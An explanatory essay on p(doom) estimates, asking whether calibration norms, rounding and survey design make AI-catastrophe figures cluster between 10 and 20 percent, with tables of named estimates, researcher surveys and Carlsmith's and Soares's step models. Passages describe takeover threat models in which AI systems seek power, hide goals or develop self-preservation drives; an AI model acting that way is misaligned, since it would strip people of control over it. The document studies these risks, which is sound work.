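# Do calibration norms pull estimates of AI catastrophe toward 10 to 20 percent?

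## What is p(doom), and what does it mean to be well calibrated?

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent disaster. Journalists and colleagues often ask people who work on AI risk for their p(doom), and several of the best-known answers are middle-range estimates, which here means figures from 10 to 20 percent. A figure in that range expresses worry without certainty, which raises the suspicion that some people may choose it partly because it sounds careful. This suspicion concerns calibration, the match between the probabilities people state and how often the events happen, which forecasters and many AI researchers treat as a mark of good judgement.

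### A degree of belief

Someone who gives a p(doom) of 20 percent is reporting how strongly she believes that AI will cause a catastrophe, not a frequency observed in past cases or necessarily the output of a formal model. *What is "p(doom)"?*, an entry in the online guide AISafety.info, compares the number with a hunch about a sports match. A spectator who gives team A a 20 percent chance might bet against it at 4 to 1, staking $4 to win $1, even if the two teams have never met. By her own estimate she gains $1 with probability 0.8 and loses $4 with probability 0.2, so her expected gain is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. She should take the bet on any better terms.

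Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity dies out, so p(doom) can be defined by a hypothetical choice instead. Imagine a wheel that destroys the world with probability p and otherwise guarantees that AI never will. A person can either spin the wheel or let history take its course. She will spin if p is low enough and refuse if it is too high. Her p(doom) is the value of p at which she is indifferent between the two.

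Critics object that nobody can check a p(doom) estimate. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* opens with John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish death records to calculate that roughly 36 of every 100 children born in the city would die before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could redo his calculation. Human extinction has never happened, so there are no such records for it. One could instead count the extinctions of other species or past causes of mass death, but the choice of what to count would largely determine the answer. The critics are right that p(doom) is not a measurement, but it is still a belief with consequences. A person whose p(doom) is 50 percent and a person whose p(doom) is 5 percent disagree about the world and would probably support different policies.

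### From a blog comment to the press

The term probably began on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in better reasoning. In May 2009 a programmer named Tim Tyler asked in a comment there why p(doom), by which he meant the probability of the end of the world from any cause, had been "so consistently overestimated". One of his guesses was that people wanted attention, which the astronomer Martin Rees had received when he mentioned a probability of 0.5 in his book *Our Final Century*. So the earliest known use of the term already came with a suspicion that people inflate the number for effect.

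Tyler used the term again in 2010, and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used it in a published discussion in late 2021. The press took it up in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn about AI in public. That December The New York Times ran an article on it, and a day later Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) reported that it was spreading quickly through the tech world. The Business Insider writer explained p(doom) as a score out of 100 but gave a personal score of "maybe 0.05", which could mean 5 percent or 0.05 percent. By September 2026, warnings about AI could reach a very large audience. When Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with such a warning, his post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026).

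People who defend stating p(doom) as a number say that words hide disagreement. When an interviewer asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her p(doom), she called herself an optimist. Asked whether that meant zero, she said it was more like 15 percent, whereas other optimists mean less than 1 percent.

People can also report the same p(doom) and mean different things by it. *Stop talking about p(doom)* (Isaac King, 2024) lists some of the meanings in use: that AI kills us within five to ten years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, or that we die shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as a person across the board). The last of these is a conditional probability. Someone who puts 50 percent on AGI arriving this century, and 30 percent on catastrophe if it does, can truthfully report either 30 percent or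 0.5 × 0.3 = 15 percent. Estimates also depend on what counts as doom. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in April 2023 that he put about 20 percent on an AI takeover following the development of powerful AI, and about 50 percent on humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building it. His estimate falls in the middle range only if a reporter uses the first figure.

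### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if about one in ten of the events she gives a 10 percent chance happen, and likewise at every other probability. The table shows a hypothetical example in which three forecasters sort 100 yes-or-no questions about the coming year into the same four groups but assign different probabilities to the groups.

| Questions in group | Came true | Share that came true | Calibrated forecaster stated | Overconfident forecaster stated | Underconfident forecaster stated |
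|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 10% | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| 30 | 6 | 20% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| 10 | 5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 9 | 90% | 90% | 99% | 75% |

Five of the 50 events in the top row happened, so 10 percent was the right forecast for them as a group. The overconfident forecaster said 2 percent, so she would expect about one of them to happen. Her forecasts are closer to 0 or 100 percent than her record supports, while the underconfident forecaster's are too close to 50 percent.

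A fourth forecaster cannot tell the groups apart and says 25 percent every time. Altogether 25 of the 100 events happened, so he is perfectly calibrated. But his forecasts are of little use for deciding which events to prepare for, because they only give the base rate, the frequency of such events overall. He lacks what forecasters call resolution, which means giving different probabilities to events that turn out differently. The scoring formulas that tournaments use reward resolution as well as calibration. The same problem can arise with p(doom). Someone who gives 10 percent to every alarming prediction she hears may turn out to be well calibrated across all of them, if one in ten comes true, but her forecasts contain no information about AI in particular.

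Confidence in this sense is distance from 50 percent. Fear of overconfidence could therefore lead a speaker who believes 2 percent to say 10. Taken alone, it could not lead a speaker who believes 60 percent to say 20, because 20 percent is farther from 50 and is a fairly confident claim that things will be fine. That shift would need another cause, such as fear of sounding alarmist or respect for colleagues whose numbers are lower.

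### One event is not a record

The table needed 100 questions, and p(doom) is only one. Even 50 questions measure calibration imprecisely. If a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance to each of 50 independent events, and 10 percent is the true chance, between three and seven of them will happen only about three-quarters of the time. The rest of the time, luck alone will make her look worse calibrated than she is.

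We can learn even less about calibration from a single event. Suppose the century ends without a catastrophe. Someone who said 10 percent gave that outcome a probability of 0.90, and someone who said 1 percent gave it 0.99, so survival favours the 1 percent forecast by a ratio of only 1.1. Someone who said 90 percent gave survival a probability of only 0.10, so the outcome favours the 10 percent forecast over the 90 percent one by nine to one. One result can therefore count heavily against a forecaster who was nearly sure of the opposite, but it cannot show that 10 percent was well calibrated and 1 percent or 20 percent was not. If doom means extinction and it happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts.

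Because a speaker cannot demonstrate good calibration on this question, listeners have to rely on weaker evidence: how she did on other questions, what reasons she gives, and how sensible her number sounds. A calibration norm could distort what people say through the last of these, since a speaker can choose a number that makes her sound calibrated.

### Two communities that prize it

Much of the discussion of calibration in AI risk comes from two overlapping groups. One is forecasters in the tradition of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who has spent decades collecting and checking numerical predictions about politics. His Good Judgment Project took part in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began in 2011, and its most accurate volunteers became known as superforecasters. They answer questions with deadlines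 and receive scores. They tend to start from a base rate and adjust in small steps as news arrives. But the organisers mostly chose near-term questions whose probability they put between about 5 and 95 percent. Success on those is some evidence of good judgement about AI, but nobody knows how well the skill carries over to an unprecedented event decades away.

The other group is the rationalist community around LessWrong, whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is also among the most pessimistic writers on AI. Its members practise stating credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as numbers, about ordinary life as well as large questions. King, who wants them to drop the term p(doom), still recommends the practice. He advises saying that you are 60 percent likely to go to the party tonight instead of saying you will probably go. Rationalists bet with each other and some use prediction markets,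 but a p(doom) given in conversation is usually not scored for accuracy.

Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gave an unusually explicit version of the norm in 2022. He wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10 percent or above 90, assuming very powerful AI arrives soon. Estimates of 10 to 20 percent fall at the low end of the range he allows, but 85 percent is also within it, so a rule like his cannot by itself explain a preference for 10 to 20.

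Some people in or near these circles doubt that the numbers serve calibration at all. King complains that many people use a high p(doom) to signal that they belong, which would push figures up. In an exchange reproduced in the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, Yudkowsky compared the number's social role to that of a "weird astrological sign". Outsiders can be harsher. The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* called this whole way of speaking pseudo-scientific.

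### Your own view and your view after hearing others

A person can hold two honest probabilities for the same event. Suppose a woman new to a village looks at the morning sky and thinks rain is 60 percent likely. Three neighbours who have farmed there for decades tell her 20 percent, and because she trusts their experience, she settles on 30. Her independent impression, the probability she reaches from the arguments and evidence alone, is 60 percent. Her all-things-considered view, which also gives weight to what other people think, is 30 percent, and she should use it to plan her day.

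In *Independent impressions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Michael Aird (2021) explains that an independent impression can take into account other people's reasons, but not the mere fact that they believe something. If a neighbour explains that an east wind always clears those clouds by noon, and the newcomer finds this convincing, her independent impression falls. Aird advises keeping track of both the independent impression and the all-things-considered view, saying which one you are reporting, and acting on the all-things-considered view.

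The distinction arose in the same small circle as p(doom), about a year earlier. *Independent impression*, the forum's encyclopedia entry on the idea, traces it to a 2008 exchange on the blog Overcoming Bias. A commenter named Rolf Nelson regretted that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before factoring in everyone else's, and Yudkowsky suggested "independent impression". The economist Robin Hanson soon questioned this sort of distinction, asking whether a fact he had looked up in an encyclopedia was his own impression or deference to the encyclopedia. The same question applies to most beliefs about AI to some degree, since few people have checked every argument they rely on. One commenter on Aird's post also doubted that anyone can keep the two numbers separate for long.

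Confusing independent impressions with estimates adjusted for other people's views distorts the overall estimate even when everyone is sincere. Suppose three people have independent impressions of 20, 60 and 60 percent, and answer in turn. The first says 20. The second averages her own 60 with the 20 she has heard and says 40. The third averages 20, 40 and his own 60 and also says 40. The three answers average 33 percent, while the impressions average about 47, because the first speaker's opinion influenced all three answers. This is why Aaron Gertler's *EA Concepts* (2018) advises people to share their impressions before adjusting them, and why a cluster of similar answers can contain fewer independent opinions than it seems to.

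### What might explain a cluster

The simplest explanation for a cluster of estimates between 10 and 20 percent is that people weigh the arguments, find them serious but inconclusive, and report what they believe. They may instead be hedging, giving a more moderate number than their all-things-considered view because they want to appear humble and well calibrated. Anchoring could also produce the cluster if people unintentionally shift their answers toward figures they have seen from Hinton and other well-known people. There may also be no cluster, since published estimates range from well under 1 percent to above 95 percent, and those between 10 and 20 may simply be the ones people remember.

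## Do stated estimates of AI catastrophe really gather between 10 and 20 percent?

Published estimates cluster only loosely, if at all, between 10 and 20 percent, with larger groups both below and above that range. In the autumn of 2026, a public, volunteer-edited table listed a p(doom) for 39 named people, including computer scientists, heads of AI companies, journalists and a livestreamer. Their estimates ranged from 0 percent (the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen) to at least 99.9 percent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). Only six gave estimates entirely between 10 and 20 percent, while ten gave 70 percent or more.

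The count depends on how we treat answers like "5 to 50 percent". We put a person in a group only if their whole answer fits there. The middle group includes 10 and 20 percent themselves, but a range that ends at exactly 10, such as the philosopher William MacAskill's 1 to 10 percent, counts in the lower group. Geoffrey Hinton's entry has two numbers, and we use his all-things-considered view of 10 to 20 percent, not his independent impression of more than 50 percent.

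| Answer | People | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 percent, or a range ending at 10 | 9 | Marc Andreessen, Grady Booch, Destiny, Yann LeCun, William MacAskill, Benjamin Mann, Casey Newton, Nate Silver, the developer known as 15 |
| 10 to 20 percent | 6 | Yoshua Bengio (20), Vitalik Buterin (12), Lex Fridman (10), Geoffrey Hinton (10–20), Lina Khan (about 15), Toby Ord (10) |
| 50 percent | 3 | Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving, Emad Mostaque |
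| 70 percent or more | 10 | Andrew Critch, David Duvenaud, Dan Hendrycks, Daniel Kokotajlo, David Krueger, Connor Leahy, Zvi Mowshowitz, Max Tegmark, Roman Yampolskiy, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| Too wide or open-ended to place | 11 | Scott Aaronson (5–50), Sam Altman (above 0), Dario Amodei (10–25), Demis Hassabis (above 0), Evan Hubinger (above 10), Holden Karnofsky (10–90), Shane Legg (5–50), Jan Leike (10–90), Elon Musk (10–30), Kevin Roose (5–15), Emmett Shear (5–50) |

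A more generous count adds Amodei, Hubinger, Musk and Roose to the middle range. It replaces each stated range with its midpoint, treats "more than 10" as 10, and drops Altman and Hassabis, who said only that their number is above zero. The middle range then has ten people, as many as gave 70 percent or more, and the median of the 37 remaining answers is 20 percent.

The count also depends on how we calculate the midpoint of a range. The arithmetic midpoint of 5 and 50 is 27.5, but the geometric midpoint is √(5 × 50), or about 16, which is roughly three times 5 and a third of 50. If we use the geometric midpoint for every range, Aaronson, Legg and Shear enter the middle range and Roose drops out of it, for a total of 12.

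Depending on the counting rule, six, ten or twelve of the 39 people fall between 10 and 20 percent. If the answers were spread evenly from 0 to 100, about four would fall there, so they do cluster somewhat. But about as many fall below 10 percent, and nobody in the table gives a point estimate between 20 and 50 percent.

### How a person gets onto a list

The 39 people listed are not a sample of any profession. People get onto such a list by giving a number when asked and having an editor hear about it. Four of the figures (Buterin's, Critch's, Destiny's and Duvenaud's) come from interviews by Liron Shapira, host of the show Doom Debates. The figures also date from different years, with Legg's range coming from a 2011 written interview and Bengio's 20 percent from July 2023. Hendrycks, now above 80 percent, had said about 20 percent two years earlier.

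PauseAI campaigns to stop AI companies from building ever more powerful systems. Its *List of p(doom) values* ranks people from most to least worried and places familiar dangers between them for comparison. One pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing (about 17 percent), sits between Amodei and Khan. The comparison makes the middle range vivid, which may be one reason people remember it.

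The non-profit Palisade Research says that the current and former employees of leading AI companies in its video interviews are an unrepresentative group, because those who agreed mostly had something to say and safety teams are over-represented. Palisade found them through its own contacts and recorded 22 people. It began releasing the videos in September 2026, and 12 of the 22 had appeared when Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech press report, described the project.

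Some middle-range estimates are lower limits. Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade was greater than 10 percent. The L.A. Times headline *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) left out the "greater than", and the summary above the article changed "the next decade" to "this decade". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind likewise said at least 10 percent, a figure he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Someone who says "at least 10" may believe 12 or 40, so people who remember only the 10 will see more agreement than there is.

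### One person, several figures

The estimates differ in their conditions as much as in their numbers. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports Hubinger's figure, which has a ten-year limit, and a figure of about 50 percent from Irving, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher. Irving's figure has no time limit and assumes that someone builds superintelligence. The two men's views could therefore be much closer than their figures.

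The breakdown behind Christiano's 2023 figures of about 20 and about 50 percent shows the same effect within one mind. He put 22 percent on AI systems taking over, either soon or further down the line. He put 20 percent on most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete: 11 points for deaths in a takeover, and 9 for deaths from other causes such as a more destructive war. For the broadest outcome, an irreversibly damaged future, he added up three parts:

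22 (takeover) + 9 (other mass death) + 15 (other lasting damage, such as a permanent dystopia) = 46 percent.

Only his 20 percent estimate for mass death falls within the 10 to 20 percent range, since his takeover estimate is two points above it. The public table lists him at 50 percent, under the broadest definition. He asked readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might give 33 percent one day and 66 percent another. Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) that he has since spoken of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

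### What thousands of researchers answered

Surveys avoid some of these problems, because the organisers choose whom to ask and everyone reads the same words. AI Impacts, a research group, has run the largest series, surveying machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round. The organisers emailed people who had published the year before at one of six leading venues, offered them $50, and kept the invitation vague so that it would not attract mainly people with strong views on risk. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15 percent) responded.

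Each respondent answered one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. Most respondents also answered a broader question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. There they had to divide 100 percent among several outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

| Event | Year | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
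| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| The same | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| The same | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Long-run impact of such machines is extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

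The wording of a question can make answers logically inconsistent. Losing control of advanced AI is one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the people asked about loss of control gave a higher mean and twice the median. No one saw both versions, so the inconsistency is in the group's answers and not in any one person's. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The question about long-run impact covers any extremely bad outcome and assumes that the machines exist, so its figure should be the highest in the table, but its mean is the lowest. Perhaps people assign less to the worst outcome when they must divide 100 percent among several.

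AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It invited 19,874 people and analysed answers from 1,580 of them, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. On the general wording, the first in the table, the mean rose to 18.3 percent and the median doubled to 10 percent. When AI Impacts pooled all three extinction questions, 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

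If 51 percent of researchers answered 10 percent or more and 26 percent answered 25 percent or more, then 25 percent answered from 10 to just under 25 percent. Nearly half answered less than 10 percent. A cluster between 10 and 20 percent could therefore include at most a quarter of the researchers. That is still a lot for such a narrow band, and by 2024 the median answer was at the bottom of that range.

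Critics say the people who reply to the AI Impacts survey are not typical. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* questions who chooses to take part, and the response rate in 2024 was only about 10 percent. Grace, who has led all four rounds, answers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. In 2023 her team looked for differences between those who replied and those who did not, and found none that would change the results much. The survey probably also has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because they now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses to find participants.

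### A middle-range mean without a middle-range crowd

Reports of the 2023 survey often lead with the mean, about 16 percent. That number sits comfortably between 10 and 20, but few individual answers need to lie near it. Suppose ten researchers give these probabilities, in percent:

0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50, 70.

The mean of the ten estimates is 16.4 percent, and the median is 5 percent. Only two of the ten people gave a middle-range estimate. The two highest estimates account for 120 of the 164 total points. If both had been 5 percent, the mean would have been 5.4 percent.

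These ten invented answers closely match the real answers to the general question in 2023, which had a mean of 16.2 percent and a median of 5 percent. Both sets have a standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean, of 23 points. Both also have an interquartile range of 19 points, which is the distance between the answer a quarter of the way up the list and the answer three-quarters of the way up (1 and 20 in the example). Other sets of answers would fit the published statistics too, but any that does must combine many low answers with a few very high ones.

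This pattern is common when answers cannot fall below zero and most are small. Someone who says 1 percent instead of 5 lowers the mean only a little, while someone who says 90 can raise it a lot. The researchers' average estimate is 16 percent, but saying that "AI researchers put the risk at 16 percent" is misleading because most of them gave lower estimates.

Language models' answers cluster around 10 percent much more tightly than human answers do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10.0 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a range of about 12 points. The middle half of the human answers alone spans 19 points, and the full set runs from 0 to 100 percent. The models' answers are hardly independent, though,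 because developers train the models on much the same text, which may well include earlier surveys.

### Different groups, different centres

Other groups' typical estimates are well away from 10 percent. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the existential-risk and AI safety communities estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median was 25 percent and their mean was 34 percent. Calibration norms are probably stronger among them than among machine-learning researchers in general, yet their median is above the 10 to 20 percent range. It is higher partly because they had chosen to work on the problem.

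*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a still higher mean, 50.5 percent, from an audience at Harvard before the event began. The question was adapted from the AI Impacts survey. The comparison with researchers is loose because the audience had chosen to attend and picked from broad bins instead of writing a number, but it does show how easily the answer changes with the population surveyed.

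*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey on the beliefs behind such differences. Field emailed it to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and roughly ten were safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in the same fellowship as Field. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), but were not asked for a p(doom).

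The ratings formed two clusters. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off a misbehaving system. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. People with the opposing "uncontrollable agent" view expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. If experts really divide this way, we should expect many low estimates and many high ones, with fewer in between.

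Field's evidence for two camps consists of correlations between statements, which would look much the same if researchers were spread smoothly between the two views. On the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, the average rating was 3.13, close to neutral, and 43 percent agreed. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry professionals 3.57, so the clearest division was between a handful of safety researchers and everyone else.

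Respondents who were more familiar with AI safety ideas tended to be more concerned. Field asked about scalable oversight, which means keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable than people. Among respondents who knew the idea well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that we can always just turn off an AI, compared with 41 percent of the others. He also asked about instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different aims to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Respondents who were more familiar with it tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that rating.

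Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature. The link could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. His own experiment offers little support for the first explanation. Respondents read either a warning about AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell or an ordinary news article, and their ratings barely moved, though one short passage is a weak test. Grace and colleagues found a similar link between familiarity and concern in their larger sample, where people who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher probabilities.

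### Round numbers

People usually state probabilities as round numbers, so answers cluster on a few values, a pattern called heaping. The economists Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari studied it in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), using a long-running survey that asked older Americans the percent chance of many events in their own lives, such as living to a certain age. Most answers were multiples of five or ten. Manski and Molinari used all of each person's answers to infer how coarsely that person rounds. Someone who only ever says 0, 50 or 100 might mean anything from 25 to 75 when they answer 50, while someone who uses every multiple of ten probably means between 5 and 15 when they answer 10.

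People usually state a p(doom) without other estimates that would show how they round. This matters because 10 and 20 percent are both round numbers. Someone who rounds to the nearest ten will say 10 or 20 for any belief between 5 and 25 percent, an interval twice as wide as the 10 to 20 range. Rounding could therefore double the number of people who appear to fall in that range, even if none of them are trying to look humble.

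In the table of 39 entries, the supposed gathering between 10 and 20 percent is largely a cluster at 10. Eleven entries use 10 as an answer, a floor or a ceiling, while only Bengio's and Hinton's use 20. If we narrow the range to 11 to 19 percent, only Buterin's 12 and Khan's 15 still lie wholly inside it.

Heaping on round numbers can also exaggerate change. Few people write 7 or 8 percent, so a survey's median tends to stay at 5 until about half the respondents say 10 or more, and then it jumps to 10. In 2023 between 41 and 51 percent of researchers gave at least 10 percent, depending on the question. In 2024 the pooled share was 51 percent. The median on the general question may therefore have doubled because of a fairly small shift in opinion.

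Some round-number estimates may not be probabilities. The psychologists Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, in *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability* (2000), argued that many people who answer 50 mean "fifty-fifty", as a way of saying they have no idea. Answers then pile up at 50 even though few of those people think the event is as likely as not. Irving's estimate of AI risk might be partly of this kind, since Smartmania reports that he compares it to a coin toss.

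Contributors to online forums have similarly argued that 5 percent often means "I cannot rule this out". A researcher who finds extinction far-fetched may think it arrogant to write 0, and 5 is the smallest number that comes readily to mind. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also describes, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern in a free-text answer, which fits this reading. People who had seriously concluded that extinction had a 5 or 10 percent chance might be expected to mention it more often, although the sample and method were different, and a person can take a risk seriously while worrying more about nearer ones.

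The AI Impacts data show that many researchers are willing to give estimates below 5 percent. On the 100-year question in 2023, the median was 5 percent and the interquartile range was 19.9 points. The lower quartile cannot be above the median, and hardly anyone writes 24.9, so the likeliest quartiles are 0.1 and 20. If that is right, about a quarter of respondents wrote 0.1 percent or less. Some who wrote 5 may still have meant it loosely, and we cannot tell whether they would have said 2 or 8 after more thought.

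## Can honest uncertainty produce a figure of 10 to 20 percent?

Someone who weighs the arguments carefully, without caring how the answer will sound, can easily arrive at a p(doom) between 10 and 20 percent. The simplest way to do so is to be unsure which of several views of AI is right and average the probabilities they imply.

### Averaging over pictures

Suppose Ana cannot decide between two pictures of advanced AI. In the dangerous picture, AI systems develop goals of their own that people cannot reliably detect or correct, and doom is 70 percent likely. In the safe picture, they remain tools whose faults people can fix as they appear, and doom is 1 percent likely. Ana gives the dangerous picture a 20 percent chance of being right and the safe one 80 percent. Her p(doom) is

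0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.14 + 0.008 = 0.148, or 14.8 percent.

Nearly all of this comes from the dangerous picture, so her answer depends mostly on how likely she thinks that picture is. With these two pictures, anyone who gives the dangerous one a chance of between about 13 and 28 percent ends up in the middle range. Many people who find the case for doom worrying but probably wrong might well be in that position.

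Ben also says 15 percent, but his estimate is the same under either picture because he thinks the outcome depends mainly on how governments behave. Now suppose researchers test a new generation of AI systems for hidden goals. Ana thinks they have a 50 percent chance of finding some if the dangerous picture is right, and a 10 percent chance if the safe one is. If they find some, her credence in the dangerous picture rises from 20 percent to (0.20 × 0.50) ÷ (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.10 ÷ 0.18, or about 56 percent, and her p(doom) rises to 39 percent. If they find nothing, her p(doom) falls to 9 percent. Ben stays at 15 percent either way, so two people who have given the same p(doom) for years can disagree sharply after one experiment.

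Ana's average can also mislead, since she thinks she probably lives in a world where the risk is only 1 percent. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates makes a similar point with a more elaborate model. Bates's best estimate of catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6 percent, and Bates argued that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3 percent. The essay was written for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that treated 7 percent and 35 percent as major departures from its own view.

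The 1.6 percent is a geometric mean, which multiplies the estimates together and takes a root instead of adding them and dividing. Ana's geometric mean would be 0.70^0.2 × 0.01^0.8, or about 2.3 percent. A reply in the discussion of *Dissolving AI Risk* objected that this is the wrong way to average over possible worlds, and Ana's case shows why. Suppose there are 1,000 worlds that match her beliefs. The dangerous picture is right in 200 of them, and 140 of those end in doom. It is wrong in the other 800, and 8 of those end in doom. In total, 148 of the 1,000 worlds end in doom, so 14.8 percent is the honest answer to the question people asked her. Bates is still right that she would tell her listeners more by adding that the risk is probably much lower and possibly much higher.

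### Multiplying steps

Ana assumed her figures, but Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, tried to build his up from parts. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) breaks one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six claims and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The route involves AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain by having power over people.

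Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, reviewed the report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Soares, 2021). He gave his own quick numbers for the same six steps. The table shows both sets, with the running product after each step.

| Step, assuming all earlier steps | Carlsmith | Product so far | Soares | Product so far |
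|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% | 85% | 85% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% | 100% | 85% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | 90% | 76.5% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 95% | 72.7% |
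| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 95% | 69.0% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% | 69.0% |

Carlsmith held his 5 percent estimate loosely. When he used low and high estimates for every step, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent with his mood and what he was thinking about. He would have added a point or two for routes that skip one of the steps. In May 2022 he wrote that his estimate had risen above 10 percent. Raising only the fifth step, from 40 to 80 percent, would bring the product to 10.3 percent, and he had told Soares that he was thinking of raising that step.

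Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5 percent but thought that multiplying the probabilities of several steps biased the answer downward. People who want to look reasonably uncertain avoid extreme probabilities at every step. If they give each of n steps about 50 percent, the product is about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the steps are about. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Six steps give 1 in 64, about 1.6 percent, and three give 1 in 8, 12.5 percent. Carlsmith's answer lies between the two.

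The steps often share a cause, so each step that happens should make people more confident about the next. Suppose Ana's route to doom has three steps, each 90 percent likely in her dangerous picture and 20 percent likely in her safe one. She should give the first step 34 percent. Each step that happens is evidence for the dangerous picture, so she should give the second 57 percent if the first happens, and the third 78 percent if both do. The product is about 15 percent. If she doesn't imagine the later steps vividly enough to update, and uses 34 percent throughout, she gets 4 percent. That is almost three-quarters lower, although her beliefs about the two pictures are the same.

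Soares also pointed out that one can apply the same method to survival. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers approach it seriously and competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might assign these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent. Multiplying them gives a 22.5 percent chance of survival, which would put doom at 77.5 percent.

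Carlsmith had foreseen part of this objection. A three-step version in his report, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, also comes to about 5 percent. But he deliberately made his numbers consistent across versions, so this is weak confirmation. In his replies to Soares he argued that some claims require many separate things to happen, such as someone being struck by lightning while a shark eats them, shortly after winning the lottery. An argument should have as many steps as its claim requires. He thought three was close to the minimum for AI catastrophe, since someone must build the AI, alignment must be hard, and we must fail. He also doubted that survival requires all three of Soares's conditions, because we might survive with less time or a less competent research community.

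Multiplying the probabilities of correlated steps does give too low a figure if the estimator forgets to update on the earlier steps, but much of the gap between 5 and 69 percent is an ordinary disagreement about AI. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's numbers for only the third and fifth steps, his answer would rise from 5 to 27 percent.

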